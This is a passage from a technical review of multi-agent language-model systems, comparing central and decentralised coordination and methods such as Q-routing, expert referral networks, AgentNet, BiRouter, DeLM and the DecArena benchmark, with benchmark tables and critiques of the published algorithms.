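The number of possible policies grows very fast. Suppose an agent makes five yes-or-no decisions and receives one of two observations between consecutive decisions. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories, so it has 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

A single agent faces a similar explosion, but it can replace its history with a running estimate of how likely each state is, which makes planning easier. Several agents with different observations have no common estimate. Each agent's best action depends on what the others have probably seen and how they will act on it.

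The proof turns this difficulty into a puzzle about tiling a grid. Each of two agents learns one position on a huge grid and must name a tile to put there, without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if their tiles break the puzzle's rules, for instance if neighbouring tiles don't match. To guarantee that they never lose a point, they must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the entire grid. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is known to be NEXP-complete, so planning for the two agents must be at least as hard.

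This result concerns the worst case, and the difficulty lies in designing the rules, which the agents then only have to follow. A short cascade is much easier to plan because one agent acts at a time and the query only moves forward, which is why the calculation in the previous section could work backwards from the last agent. A mesh in which agents can't see each other's queues is closer to the worst case, so its designers will usually have to settle for approximate rules. If the agents could freely share every observation, they could plan as one agent, and the planning problem would again be in PSPACE.

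### Central teams and peer teams on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of agents in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. The first was a single agent, and the second was a group of independent agents whose outputs the system simply joined together. In a central team, an orchestrator divided the task among other agents and combined their results. In a decentralised team, every agent debated with every other until they reached a consensus. A hybrid had both an orchestrator and discussion among peers. The decentralised agents didn't hand queries on, so these results bear only indirectly on self-routing.

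Kim and colleagues gave all the arrangements the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget. The table shows average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central team | Peer team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
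| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The gap between central and peer teams was never more than about five points, and the type of task mattered much more. Financial analysis is easy to divide, with one agent reading the news and another reading the company's filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that each depend on the last, and teams wasted their budget discussing them. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, central teams scored 27.8% and single agents 34.4%. The software and terminal results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there may be due to chance.

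Kim and colleagues also report how much each arrangement amplified errors. The factors were 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer teams, 5.1 for hybrids, 4.4 for central teams and 1.0 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues used the tokens the agents wrote to estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, so a factor of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was typically between 1.1 and 1.3. The token-based factors also didn't predict performance once other features of the teams were taken into account.

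Agents left out information they already had in 8.3% of cases in central teams and 11.2% in peer teams, against 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. Contradictions occurred in 9.1% of cases in central teams and 11.5% in peer teams. An orchestrator that checks the work seems to help, but peers catch many of the same errors. Checking added many turns of reasoning in both designs, which needed 26 to 28 turns where a single agent needed about seven.

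On web research, the controller's ability mattered less than the workers'. Teams with a weak controller and strong workers beat teams with a strong controller and weak workers in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak controller leading strong workers even beat an all-strong team, by 0.42 to 0.32, but with OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed teams did worse than all-strong ones.

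When agents choose their own work instead of debating, the results also depend on the rules they follow. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that coding teams with tasks assigned in advance had a median speed 1.36 times that of a single agent. Teams that claimed their own tasks were slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents that acted in sequence and could choose their own roles or abstain outperformed a central coordinator by 14%. In a smaller pilot, they outperformed a fully decentralised arrangement by 44%. The sequential design, like DiSRouter, combines local choices with an imposed order. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied agents' freedom continuously and found no setting that was best in every domain.

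### Replacing the main agent with a shared record

The strongest recent results for a decentralised design come from Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*. Their system, DeLM, has no main agent. Its agents share a queue of tasks and a log of findings. Each agent claims a task, works on it and adds short entries to the log, including failed approaches so that others can avoid them. Agents can copy each other's files, and each submits its own complete solution.

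Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with the coding tools Codex and Claude Code, both as single agents and with a main agent directing sub-agents. The table gives average accuracy and total cost per task.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Main agent with sub-agents | DeLM with two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7%, $9.01 | 71.7%, $25.80 | 85.0%, $13.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7%, $20.31 | 80.0%, $30.88 | 93.3%, $17.91 |
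| DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3%, $9.40 | 90.0%, $24.97 | 98.3%, $16.83 |
| DeepSWE v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7%, $12.01 | 50.0%, $19.83 | 88.3%, $12.15 |

DeLM was also 1.25 to 2.02 times as fast as the single agent. Mao and colleagues divide DeLM's cost by the number of agents to get a "cost per submission", which makes it look cheaper than a single agent in every case. But a user who needs one solution pays the full cost in the table. With GPT-6 Astra, DeLM's full cost was 50% to 80% higher than the single agent's.

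Mao and colleagues chose only ten tasks from each benchmark, picking ones that took a single agent a long time. Results varied between the three runs, with standard deviations of up to 13 points. The 50% for Claude's sub-agents is partly due to a Claude Code setting that ends a run after ten minutes of waiting for sub-agents, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a general weakness in central control.

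Mao and colleagues made a fairer comparison on SWE-bench Verified by building DeLM on the same software as AOrchestra, which has a central orchestrator. Using Gemini 3 Flash, two DeLM agents scored 63.7% and AOrchestra scored 55.3%, and both systems cost $0.24 per task. On OOLONG, a benchmark that requires exact counting over long records, DeLM scored 53.3%, slightly below a central system's 56.0%. The central system counted with code, while DeLM relied on notes in ordinary language.

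DeLM's shared log and queue do part of a controller's job. The queue ensures that only one agent can claim a task, and the software keeps every agent informed of which others are still running. The agents therefore make their own decisions but rely on a central store of information. DeLM offers no privacy between agents, and the work would probably stall if the shared store failed.

Mao and colleagues measured the store's contribution by making two agents message each other directly instead of using it. With GPT-6 Astra, the pair's speed fell from 1.54 to 1.09 times that of a single agent, and with Claude it fell from 2.02 to 1.03 times. Hiding what the other agent was working on slowed them even more, to 0.87 and 0.82 times, because they often duplicated work. This may also explain why the coding teams that claimed their own tasks were slower than one agent.

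Accuracy changed much less. Removing any one of these features lowered it by at most 3.3 points, while DeLM's lead over the single agent on Terminal-Bench was 12 to 13 points. The shared information clearly explains the speed, but much of the gain in accuracy may come simply from having a second agent.

The gain over central teams is consistent with the theorem. A main agent with access to the whole log could in principle have decided just as well. But the main agents in those teams worked from their sub-agents' reports and spent much of their time waiting. On one task with four agents, Claude Code's main agent waited 73% of the time, while DeLM's agents waited 2%.

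### Supervisors against agents that hand off

LangChain tested handing on more directly, comparing two designs that its own software is made to build. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) used 100 customer-service tasks for a shop, with GPT-4o as every agent. In the "supervisor" design, a central agent delegated each request and was the only one that could reply to the customer. In the "swarm" design, any agent could hand the conversation to any other, and the active agent replied directly. Fu-Hinthorn added up to six irrelevant fields, such as car repair and pharmacy, each with 19 tools of its own.

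The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor throughout and used fewer tokens. The supervisor's main problem was that it introduced mistakes when it reworded the other agents' replies, much as the relays did in Ao and colleagues' experiment. Its score rose by nearly 50% after changes that included letting it forward replies unaltered, and the swarm's slight lead is over this improved version. A single agent with all the tools did a little better than either design when there was one irrelevant field, but fell well behind when there were two or more.

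Every task needed only one specialist, so the test shows little about queries that must pass through several agents. Each agent in the swarm also had information about all the others, which is possible with seven agents but much harder with hundreds. DecArena, a benchmark that tests large networks, includes no score for a central controller.

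## How does an agent in a mesh choose whom to hand a query to?

An agent in a cascade decides only whether to keep a query, because the designer has already fixed which agent comes next. An agent in a mesh must also choose among its neighbours. The best rule for a cascade extends to this case. Let Vⱼ be the highest expected utility available once neighbour j has the query, counting everyone j could pass it to, and let h be the cost of a hop. Then

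Vᵢ = max(pᵢ − αcᵢ, highest Vⱼ among agent i's neighbours − h).

In a cascade, the calculation starts with the last agent and works backwards. A mesh has no last agent, and two neighbours' values can depend on each other, so agents usually have to estimate these values from experience.

Accurate estimates would also prevent loops. If agent i's best choice is to hand a query to agent j, Vⱼ must exceed Vᵢ by h. Because the value rises with every hop, the query can't return to an agent it has left. Wrong or outdated estimates can still allow loops, so practical systems need an extra rule, such as a limit on hops.

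### Learning from the neighbours' estimates

Engineers met this problem long before language models, with packets, the small blocks of data that computers pass to one another across a network. Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, proposed a method called Q-routing in 1993. Each computer x keeps a table of estimates Qₓ(d, y), the time it would take to deliver a packet to destination d by way of neighbour y. It sends the packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate. That neighbour immediately replies with t, its own lowest estimate of the time remaining. If the packet waited for a time q in x's queue and took a time s to transmit, the update is

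new estimate = old estimate + η × (q + s + t − old estimate),

where η is the learning rate, usually 0.5 in their experiments.

Suppose computer x estimates that a packet will take 12 units of time to reach its destination through neighbour y and 15 through neighbour w, so it sends the packet to y. The packet waits 5 units in the queue and takes 1 to transmit, and y replies with an estimate of 14 more. The total is now 20, 8 more than expected. x raises its estimate for y by half of that difference, to 16, and sends the next packet to w. x has learned to avoid a delay before the first packet arrives and without a map of the network.

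Boyan and Littman tested this on a simulated network of 36 computers. In light traffic, Q-routing did about as well as sending every packet along the shortest path, which is the best policy when there are no queues. In heavy traffic, the shortest paths overloaded two computers in the centre, while Q-routing learned to send some packets along longer routes. It also adapted quickly when the experimenters cut links.

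It adapted much less well when traffic eased. In the example, x updates only the estimate for the neighbour it uses, so its estimate for y stays at 16 as long as w looks faster, even if the congestion beyond y has cleared. Boyan and Littman tried having each computer ask all its neighbours for their current estimates before every decision. This removed the problem in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the computers kept switching together between two bottlenecks, and packets took longer than with the basic method.

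A packet carries the address of its destination, but nobody knows in advance which agent can answer a query. One method in the DecArena benchmark uses Q-routing for queries, which requires replacing the address with something else, such as the query's subject.

### Learning whom to refer a problem to

KhudaBukhsh, Jansen and Carbonell (2016), in *Distributed Learning in Expert Referral Networks*, studied a system closer to self-routing. In their networks, each expert, human or automated, knows a few colleagues and refers a problem it can't solve to one of them.

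*Proactive Skill Posting in Referral Networks*, by KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, gives an example with five experts. A user asks an expert who has a 20% chance of solving the problem and, if that expert fails, picks another with the same chance. The user gets a solution 36% of the time. If the first expert, after failing, instead refers the user to a colleague with an 80% chance, the user gets a solution 84% of the time.

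The expert has to learn which colleague that is. In the method they propose, called DIEL (distributed interval estimation learning), each expert records every colleague's successes and failures on each topic and picks the colleague with the highest value of

m + s/√n,

where m is the colleague's success rate, n the number of results on record and s their standard deviation. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as results accumulate. Each record starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that the formula works from the beginning.

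Suppose one colleague has 12 successes in 16 results, for a score of 0.75 + 0.11 = 0.86. An untried colleague has only the two imaginary results and scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so the expert sends it the next problem. If the untried colleague fails, its score drops to 0.67 and the expert returns to the first colleague. If it succeeds, its score stays at 1.00 until its first real failure. The formula makes an expert try every colleague early on, which basic Q-routing doesn't do.

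In *Robust Learning in Expert Networks*, KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen compared DIEL with nine other learning methods in 1,000 simulated networks. Each network had 100 experts, who knew about 16 colleagues on average, and the problems covered ten topics. An expert could make one referral per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at two stages of learning, measured in samples per circle of colleagues.

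| How experts chose a colleague | After 500 samples | After 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| Highest success rate so far | 70.6 | 74.7 |
| Double Q-learning | 70.2 | 75.9 |
| DIEL | 67.7 | 78.0 |
| Ideal choice, with every expert's skill known | 79.5 | 79.5 |

DIEL started more slowly because it spent referrals on testing colleagues, but it finished within 1.5 points of the ideal. When the experimenters replaced 5% of the experts every 50 rounds, it still ended at 76.9%. Each expert learned only from its own referrals, so DIEL needed no shared record of who was good at what, but every expert had to discover poor colleagues for itself.

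Experts can learn faster whom to refer queries to if their colleagues advertise their own skills. In *Proactive Skill Posting*, each expert told its colleagues its two best topics at the start, and they counted the success rate it claimed as their first two results for that expert. Exaggerating would gain an expert referrals, so the method penalized each failure with a probability equal to the claimed skill. Under this rule, the lie that gained the most referrals was exaggerating both skills, which brought in only about 3% more than honesty in the long run. Understating both brought in 18% fewer.

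These simulations leave out the decision discussed in the earlier sections, because their experts always know whether they have solved a problem and always identify its topic correctly. A language model can be confident in a wrong answer, and would then never refer the query. Thousands of trial referrals would also take far more computation with language models than in a simulation.

### AgentNet, step by step

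AgentNet, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, applies similar ideas to language models. Each agent has a *router*, which decides what to do with a task, and an *executor*, which does the work. The same language model runs both, but they have separate memories.

When a task arrives, the system first describes the abilities the task requires, such as reasoning, language and knowledge, as a list of numbers. It compares this list with a similar one for each agent, and the agent with the closest match becomes the entry agent.

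The entry agent's router then searches its memory for the most similar steps from past tasks. Each entry contains the task, what had happened so far and what the agent did. With these examples in its prompt, the router chooses one of three actions:

- forward the task, unchanged, to another agent
- split it, do the part that suits the agent and send the rest elsewhere
- execute the whole task.

An agent that splits a task passes on its results but not its reasons for splitting the task that way. Yang and colleagues intend this to stop one agent's planning mistakes from spreading to the next.

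After each task, the system updates the memories of the agents that took part. If an agent's memory is full, its language model picks the least useful entry to remove before a new one is added, based on how often and how recently the agent has used each entry and how unusual the entry is. The system also adjusts the agents' ability profiles to reflect what they did successfully. Agents that start out identical can therefore become specialists.

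The links between agents change too. Each link has a weight, which the system updates by the rule

new weight = d × old weight + (1 − d) × success on this task,

where d is between 0 and 1. The system removes links whose weight falls below a threshold. In one example, every link started at 1.00. If d were 0.9 and the threshold 0.5, a link would survive six complete failures in a row, with a weight of 0.53, and disappear after the seventh, at 0.48.

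### What the printed algorithm does

Each router chooses among the three actions on its own, but the published algorithm picks the next agent by comparing the ability profiles of all the other agents. Every agent therefore needs up-to-date copies of those profiles or access to a shared directory.

The comparison also includes every agent except the current one, even those whose links have been pruned. In the method as printed, the link weights and pruning therefore have no effect on where a task goes. The comparison also doesn't account for how busy an agent is, whereas DEALS, a later system that used AgentNet as a baseline, does.

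A more serious problem appears when two agents in a row forward a task. Suppose agents A, B and C match the task with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A gets the task first because it is the best match. If A forwards the task, it goes to B, the best match other than A. If B forwards it too, it goes back to A, the best match other than B. The algorithm stops when a task returns to an agent it has already visited, so it stops at A without an answer, and the task never reaches C.

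So forwarding alone can reach only the two best-matching agents, however large the network is. The algorithm does prevent infinite loops, as Yang and colleagues say, but it does so by abandoning the task. The task is also abandoned after a split that leaves any part unfinished, because the current agent doesn't change and is already on the list of visited agents. Choosing the next agent only from those not yet visited would fix the forwarding problem.

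The system they tested probably worked differently from the printed algorithm. In their worked example, a question about the correct order of adjectives passes through five agents. Agents 0, 1 and 2 each forward it, agent 3 works out the order and picks an answer, and agent 4 confirms it. The printed algorithm can't produce three forwards in a row. One of their experiments also randomises the "next agent ID", which suggests that the language model names the next agent itself. If so, the published formula doesn't describe how the agents behind the results chose where to send a query. The example also gives little reason to think they chose well, since the question visited the agents in numerical order.

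### How much of AgentNet's success comes from routing?

The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini for every agent and covered competition mathematics (MATH), introductory programming (APPS) and varied reasoning puzzles (BBH). The table gives the percentage of problems that AgentNet and the closest competing methods solved.

| System | MATH | APPS | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | 85.0 | 58.0 | 86.0 |
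| AFLOW, which searches for a good workflow | 85.0 | 37.0 | 75.0 |
| MetaGPT, a team with fixed roles | 73.6 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Synapse, one agent shown past solutions | 77.1 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Self-consistency, one agent taking a majority vote | 54.3 | 43.0 | 85.0 |

AgentNet was the only system near the top on all three benchmarks. It tied for first on MATH and came second to a single agent on APPS. Its only outright lead, on BBH, was by one question out of 100.

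With three agents, training on earlier tasks raised the score from 77.9% to 85.0% on MATH, from 76% to 86% on BBH and from 23% to 32% on API-Bank, a test of using software tools. These gains don't show that the agents learned to route well, because the same training filled the executors' memories with worked examples, which can help a great deal on their own. On MATH, Synapse, which uses examples without routing, scored 21 points more than ReAct, a single agent that reasons in steps without examples.

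A test on BBH examined routing more directly by replacing parts of the router's decision with random choices. AgentNet did better than all the randomised versions. Choosing the action at random hurt performance more than choosing the next agent at random. Yang and colleagues explain that a badly chosen agent can often still complete the task. This is to be expected when every agent runs on the same model and differs only in its memories. Going from three agents to nine, with a somewhat larger memory for each, only raised the score during training from 80.4% to 81.2%.

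These experiments therefore give weak evidence about the harder problem of finding the one agent among many that can answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their routers chose from a small set of candidates, and that finding the right agent among hundreds or thousands remains unsolved, especially when the agents are built on different models.

### BiRouter's two criteria

*Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes BiRouter, a method for agents that know only part of the network. An agent sees the query, the messages from every agent that has worked on it so far, and descriptions of itself and the agents it can pass the task to. Each agent does some of the work and then chooses a successor, without assessing whether it can answer the query. One possible successor is a special agent called the Finisher, which writes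 up the answer and ends the chain.

BiRouter gives each candidate agent two scores. The *importance* score measures how relevant the candidate's abilities are to the original query. The *gap* score measures how well suited the candidate is to act next, given what other agents have already done. On a word problem, an agent that checks answers may be important to the task as a whole but a poor choice before there is an answer to check.

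The two scores are combined with a third number, the candidate's *credit*, which reflects its past reliability:

combined score = credit × (0.3 × importance + 0.7 × gap).

Yang, Qu and colleagues set the weights through trials on two of the test benchmarks, balancing accuracy against the number of tokens used. After each task, a language model assesses how the agents performed and raises or lowers their credit.

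A formula called softmax then turns the combined scores into probabilities. Each candidate's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the total for all the candidates. For example:

| Candidate | Importance | Gap | Combined score, with credit of 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 43% |
| Checker | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 31% |
| Finisher | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 27% |

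The Reasoner's combined score is three times the Finisher's, yet the Finisher still has more than a one-in-four chance of ending the task too early. This is because softmax depends on the differences between scores, which are small when all the scores lie between 0 and 1. Credit has a weak effect for the same reason, and cutting the Reasoner's credit to zero would lower its probability of being chosen only to 27%. The chains in the paper's examples look far less random than this, so the tested system may have picked the highest score or scaled up the scores before applying softmax.

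An agent chooses a successor before writing the message, so the agent can tailor the message to what that successor needs. When the experimenters hid the successor's identity from the agent writing the message, accuracy fell by more than three points on both benchmarks where they tested this.

### What BiRouter learns from

BiRouter's scores come from a small neural network that takes the descriptions and the task history as input. To train it, Yang, Qu and colleagues had a language model invent queries in 115 subject areas and propose several sequences of agents for each one. The language model then ranked the agents in each sequence by how critical they were. These rankings became the importance scores, which were lowered for agents in long, expensive sequences.

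Each agent's gap score came from its position: 1 for the agent due next, 1/2 for the one after it, 1/3 for the one after that, and 0 for an agent whose turn had passed. BiRouter thus learns from a language model's plans, whereas an expert in a referral network learns from which colleagues actually succeed. BiRouter's training doesn't test whether an agent described as good at arithmetic can do it, and only the credit score can correct a misleading description later.

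That correction worked well when the experimenters doubled the size of the network by adding agents instructed to give wrong answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 94.1% to 92.4% when credit could vary, and from 92.3% to 84.8% when every agent's credit was fixed at 1. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it fell by about one point when credit could vary and seven when it was fixed.

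### BiRouter with a full and a partial view

In the main comparison, every agent could see every other agent, and all of them used GPT-4o-mini. BiRouter averaged 91.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 84.9% for a single agent and 87.2% for DyLAN, the best of the other team methods with results on all six. DyLAN and a similar method, MaAS, change the team during a task but rely on a central planner.

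A second test limited each agent to three randomly chosen others.

| System | GSM8K, all visible | GSM8K, three visible | HumanEval, all visible | HumanEval, three visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 87.5% | – | 87.1% | – |
| DyLAN | 90.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 68.3% |
| MaAS | 92.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% | 79.3% |
| BiRouter | 94.1% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 89.6% |

BiRouter lost only about two points when its agents had a partial view. On HumanEval, DyLAN lost 22 points and MaAS nearly 14, which left both worse than one agent working alone. DyLAN and MaAS were built to use the overview that the restriction removed, so their losses are weak evidence about BiRouter. The single agent is a better comparison, and BiRouter with a partial view beat it by 4.5 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on HumanEval.

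Much of that lead may come from having several agents look at a problem and stop at the right time. Without the Finisher, every chain ran for five steps, which nearly doubled the tokens used and lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 90.1%, so extra agents could make an answer worse. None of the ablations chose successors at random, as AgentNet's did, so we can't tell how much the importance and gap scores contribute.

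### What an agent has to know about the others

| Method | What an agent knows about others | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Q-routing | One time estimate per neighbour and destination | Neighbours' replies and measured delays |
| Expert referral networks | A record of results per colleague and topic | The expert's own referrals, and sometimes colleagues' claims |
| AgentNet, as printed | An ability profile of every agent | Updates after each task |
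| BiRouter | A description and credit score for each possible successor, and the task's history | Written profiles and a language model's assessments |

These requirements grow differently with the size of the network. An expert with 16 colleagues and ten topics keeps 160 records, whether the network has 100 members or 100,000. In AgentNet, a network of 1,000 agents would need nearly a million copies of ability profiles if each agent stored a profile of every other agent. A shared directory would need only 1,000 profiles, but the network would then depend on a central component again.

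BiRouter's descriptions are as local as an expert's records, but it keeps one credit score per agent for the whole network, so agents owned by different companies would have to agree on who assesses them. Each agent also receives all the earlier messages about a task, which exposes more of the user's data with every hop.

Only Q-routing gives an agent information about agents beyond its neighbours. Suppose an agent can hand a query to a specialist with a 60% chance of answering it, or to a generalist with a 40% chance and a contact that has a 90% chance. If extra hops use little time or compute, the generalist is the better choice. An agent using AgentNet's profiles or BiRouter's descriptions would choose the specialist, because they cover only what the next agent can do itself. In Q-routing, the generalist's reply would include the value of its contact.

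AgentNet already collects something close to this information. Its link weights record how well tasks turned out after one agent passed them to another, so they could also reflect the work of agents further along. An agent could store the weights of its own links and use them to choose where to send the next task, without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

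## Can current models find the right agent in a large network?

AgentNet's routers chose among a handful of agents, most of which could have done the task. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. Its networks have 10 to 1,000 agents, and only one agent has each tool that a task requires. Agents that relied on local information completed 1.5% to 6.4% of tasks, depending on the language model. Two other methods completed 54% and 73% with their best models, but one required agents to exchange information beforehand and the other sent every request to every neighbour.

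### The networks and their tools

An agent in DecArena sees only its own tools, the identities of its neighbours and the messages it receives, with no map of the network or list of which agents own which tools. Agents have about six neighbours on average, and a path connects any two agents. Cheng and colleagues built networks of 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents, each in three shapes. One has random links, one favours links between agents with the same speciality, and one favours links to agents that already have many links.

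The tools are artificial. A "transform" turns one string of characters into another, and a "merge" combines two or more strings into one. The output depends on a secret key that stays with the tool's owner, so a model can't work it out from the tool's name. The request has to reach the owner, which runs the tool and sends back the result. This design prevents a capable model from skipping the search and answering the question itself, but it also makes the tasks unlike most real work, where requests are ambiguous and more than one agent might be able to handle them.

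The full collection has more than 100,000 tools, but each network contains only 372, and the tasks use 186 of those. An agent in a 10-agent network owns about 37 tools on average. In a 1,000-agent network, at least 628 agents own none and can only pass requests along. The paper gives the number of tasks as 160 in its introduction and 140 everywhere else.

### One task, step by step

The paper's example of a task has three steps:

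1. Run the transforms "green river" and "amber maple" on the text Z4P3.
2. Combine the two outputs with the merge "red nova".
3. Run the transform "blue comet" on the result.

Suppose agent A receives this task and owns only amber maple, which it runs immediately. To find green river, it has to pick a neighbour without knowing who owns the tool. It picks B, which doesn't own green river either but forwards the request to C. C runs the tool and sends the result back to A through B.

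A now has both inputs for red nova, which belongs to its neighbour D. A must wait for D's reply before requesting blue comet, because that tool takes D's output as its input. Blue comet belongs to G, three hops away through E and F. Each agent on the way chooses where to send the request, so A may never receive any information about F. When G's result comes back, A submits it as the final answer. A single misrouted request or miscopied string at any point would make that answer wrong.

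### The three scores

*Success* is the percentage of tasks whose final output is exactly right. Partial progress counts for nothing.

*Collaboration* covers the required tools that the entry agent doesn't own. It averages the share of those tools that the agents requested, the share whose results came back, and the share whose results were correct in the submission. If the entry agent owns all the required tools, the run automatically scores 100%.

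*Efficiency* is also an average of three parts. The first divides a reference number of visits, one more than the distance to the farthest tool, by the actual number. In the example the reference is 4, but even a perfect search must involve seven agents, so this part can be at most 57%. The second is 100% divided by the average number of neighbours that an agent contacts when it forwards a request. The third compares the number of message rounds with an ideal number, which here is 1 + 2 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 13. A perfect run would therefore score about 86% overall.

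An agent that gives up immediately also gets a high efficiency score. With one method, Muse Glimmer 30B scored 99.3% on efficiency but completed 1.7% of the tasks.

### Results by model

The table shows success for the three main approaches. Its figures come from the paper's detailed results because the paper's summary table labels several rows Qwen3.8 27B, while the detailed results list them under other models.

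| Model | Local information only | Requests to all neighbours | GraphHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 5.0% | 56.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.4% | 71.3% | 30.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2.5% | 72.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1.5% | 15.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3.3% | 20.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.2% | 40.6% | 53.7% |

In the random networks, the low scores in the first column are unsurprising, because the experimenters distributed the tools without regard to subject or position, and nothing an agent can see indicates which neighbour to choose. If a tool is three hops away and each agent on the way picks at random from six neighbours, only one of which is right, the request reaches the owner once in 216 attempts on average, however capable the model is. The other two network shapes offer clues. In the networks organised by speciality, for example, about 80% of tools belong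 to an agent with the matching subject. But the paper doesn't report success for each shape, so we can't tell whether the models used these clues.

Without clues, an agent can still search by trying one neighbour after another and remembering what happened. The models were bad at this too. When they were shown a history of their earlier requests, their success rate was still between 2.1% and 6.2%. Qwen3.8 27B is listed at 7.8% when instructed to seek help and avoid rejecting requests.

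Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found the same weakness in a much simpler setting. An agent had to send 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent could learn this only from the results. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. In larger experiments, prompting agents to balance trying new peers against using the best one so far often did worse than choosing peers at random. A formula with a bonus for uncertainty, much like the one KhudaBukhsh and colleagues used in expert referral networks, did help.

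DecArena's simpler learning methods also failed. A version of Q-routing reached 1.7% to 5.0%, and two methods that stored successful experiences reached 1.1% to 5.3%. The Q-routing version learns only when a tool's result comes back, which rarely happens at first, whereas Boyan and Littman's original learns from every hop.

### GraphHarness

Cheng and colleagues' method, GraphHarness, adds a warm-up before the test, in which agents work on practice tasks that don't appear in the test and exchange short notes with their neighbours. The notes cover the abilities that agents advertise, the links around them and the results of earlier requests. Each round of exchange carries information one hop further, and the tested version covers two hops.

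An agent keeps these notes unchanged during the test. It also has a second set, which its language model updates after seeing how each request turns out. To route a request, the model reads both sets and scores every neighbour.

Both parts seem to help. With the second set of notes alone, Gemma 12B, Gemma 4 26B and Muse Glimmer 30B completed 17.5%, 19.1% and 20.6% of tasks. The warm-up added 11 to 18 percentage points. The smallest model completed 35.1% with both sets of notes, compared with 5.2% for Qwen3.8 27B with neither. Information about the network therefore mattered much more than model size, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that central routers lack information about past performance.

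The paper's headline gain of 48.5 points for GraphHarness is over agents that have only local information. GraphHarness beats sending requests to all neighbours by 13.1 points on the same model, but does worse than it on three of the six models.

It is also unclear how well the method works in large networks. In the 10-agent networks, no two agents are more than two hops apart, so every agent can learn about every other during the warm-up, which in effect gives each one its own copy of a central directory. In a 1,000-agent network where each agent has six neighbours, two hops cover only about 40 agents. Cheng and colleagues don't report success by network size, so most of the 53.7% could come from the small networks.

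Other tests suggest that size is a serious problem. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), agents that could message only their neighbours had to complete tasks such as electing a single leader or pairing up without conflicts. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, success fell to nearly zero at 100 agents. *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) reports a similarly sharp decline when each agent holds part of a list that the group must sort.

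### Sending the request to everyone

In *flooding*, an agent forwards a request to all its neighbours, and each of them does the same. This requires no information about which agent has which tool, and it will find any reachable tool if it runs for long enough. In *Search and Replication in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2002) studied flooding in Gnutella, a file-sharing network without a central directory. They found that it scales badly because nodes often receive the same request from several neighbours. Limiting the number of hops reduces the traffic, but the search can miss the file if the limit is low, and it burdens the whole network if the limit is high.

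Suppose a network has 1,000 agents with six neighbours each, and every agent forwards a request once to all of them. That produces 6,000 messages, although 999 would be enough to reach everyone. A computer in Gnutella could process each message quickly, but in a network of language models each message can require a model call. If every message required a call at a tenth of a cent, finding a single tool would cost $6.

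DecArena's efficiency score understates how many more visits a flood makes than a targeted search. If the tool is four hops away, the reference number of visits is 5, so the flood scores less than 0.1% on visits. It scores 17% for contacting six neighbours at a time, but 100% on rounds, because a flood always takes the shortest path. Its average is 39%. A targeted search that made 50 visits, contacted one neighbour at a time and used the ideal number of rounds would score 70%. That is only 31 points higher, although the flood makes 120 times as many visits.

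With Muse Glimmer 30B, flooding scored 36.7% on efficiency and GraphHarness 66.3%. The two methods could therefore differ enormously in how many model calls they make, but the paper doesn't report the calls or tokens each used. With Gemma 4 26B, GraphHarness succeeded less than half as often as flooding and scored only four points higher on efficiency.

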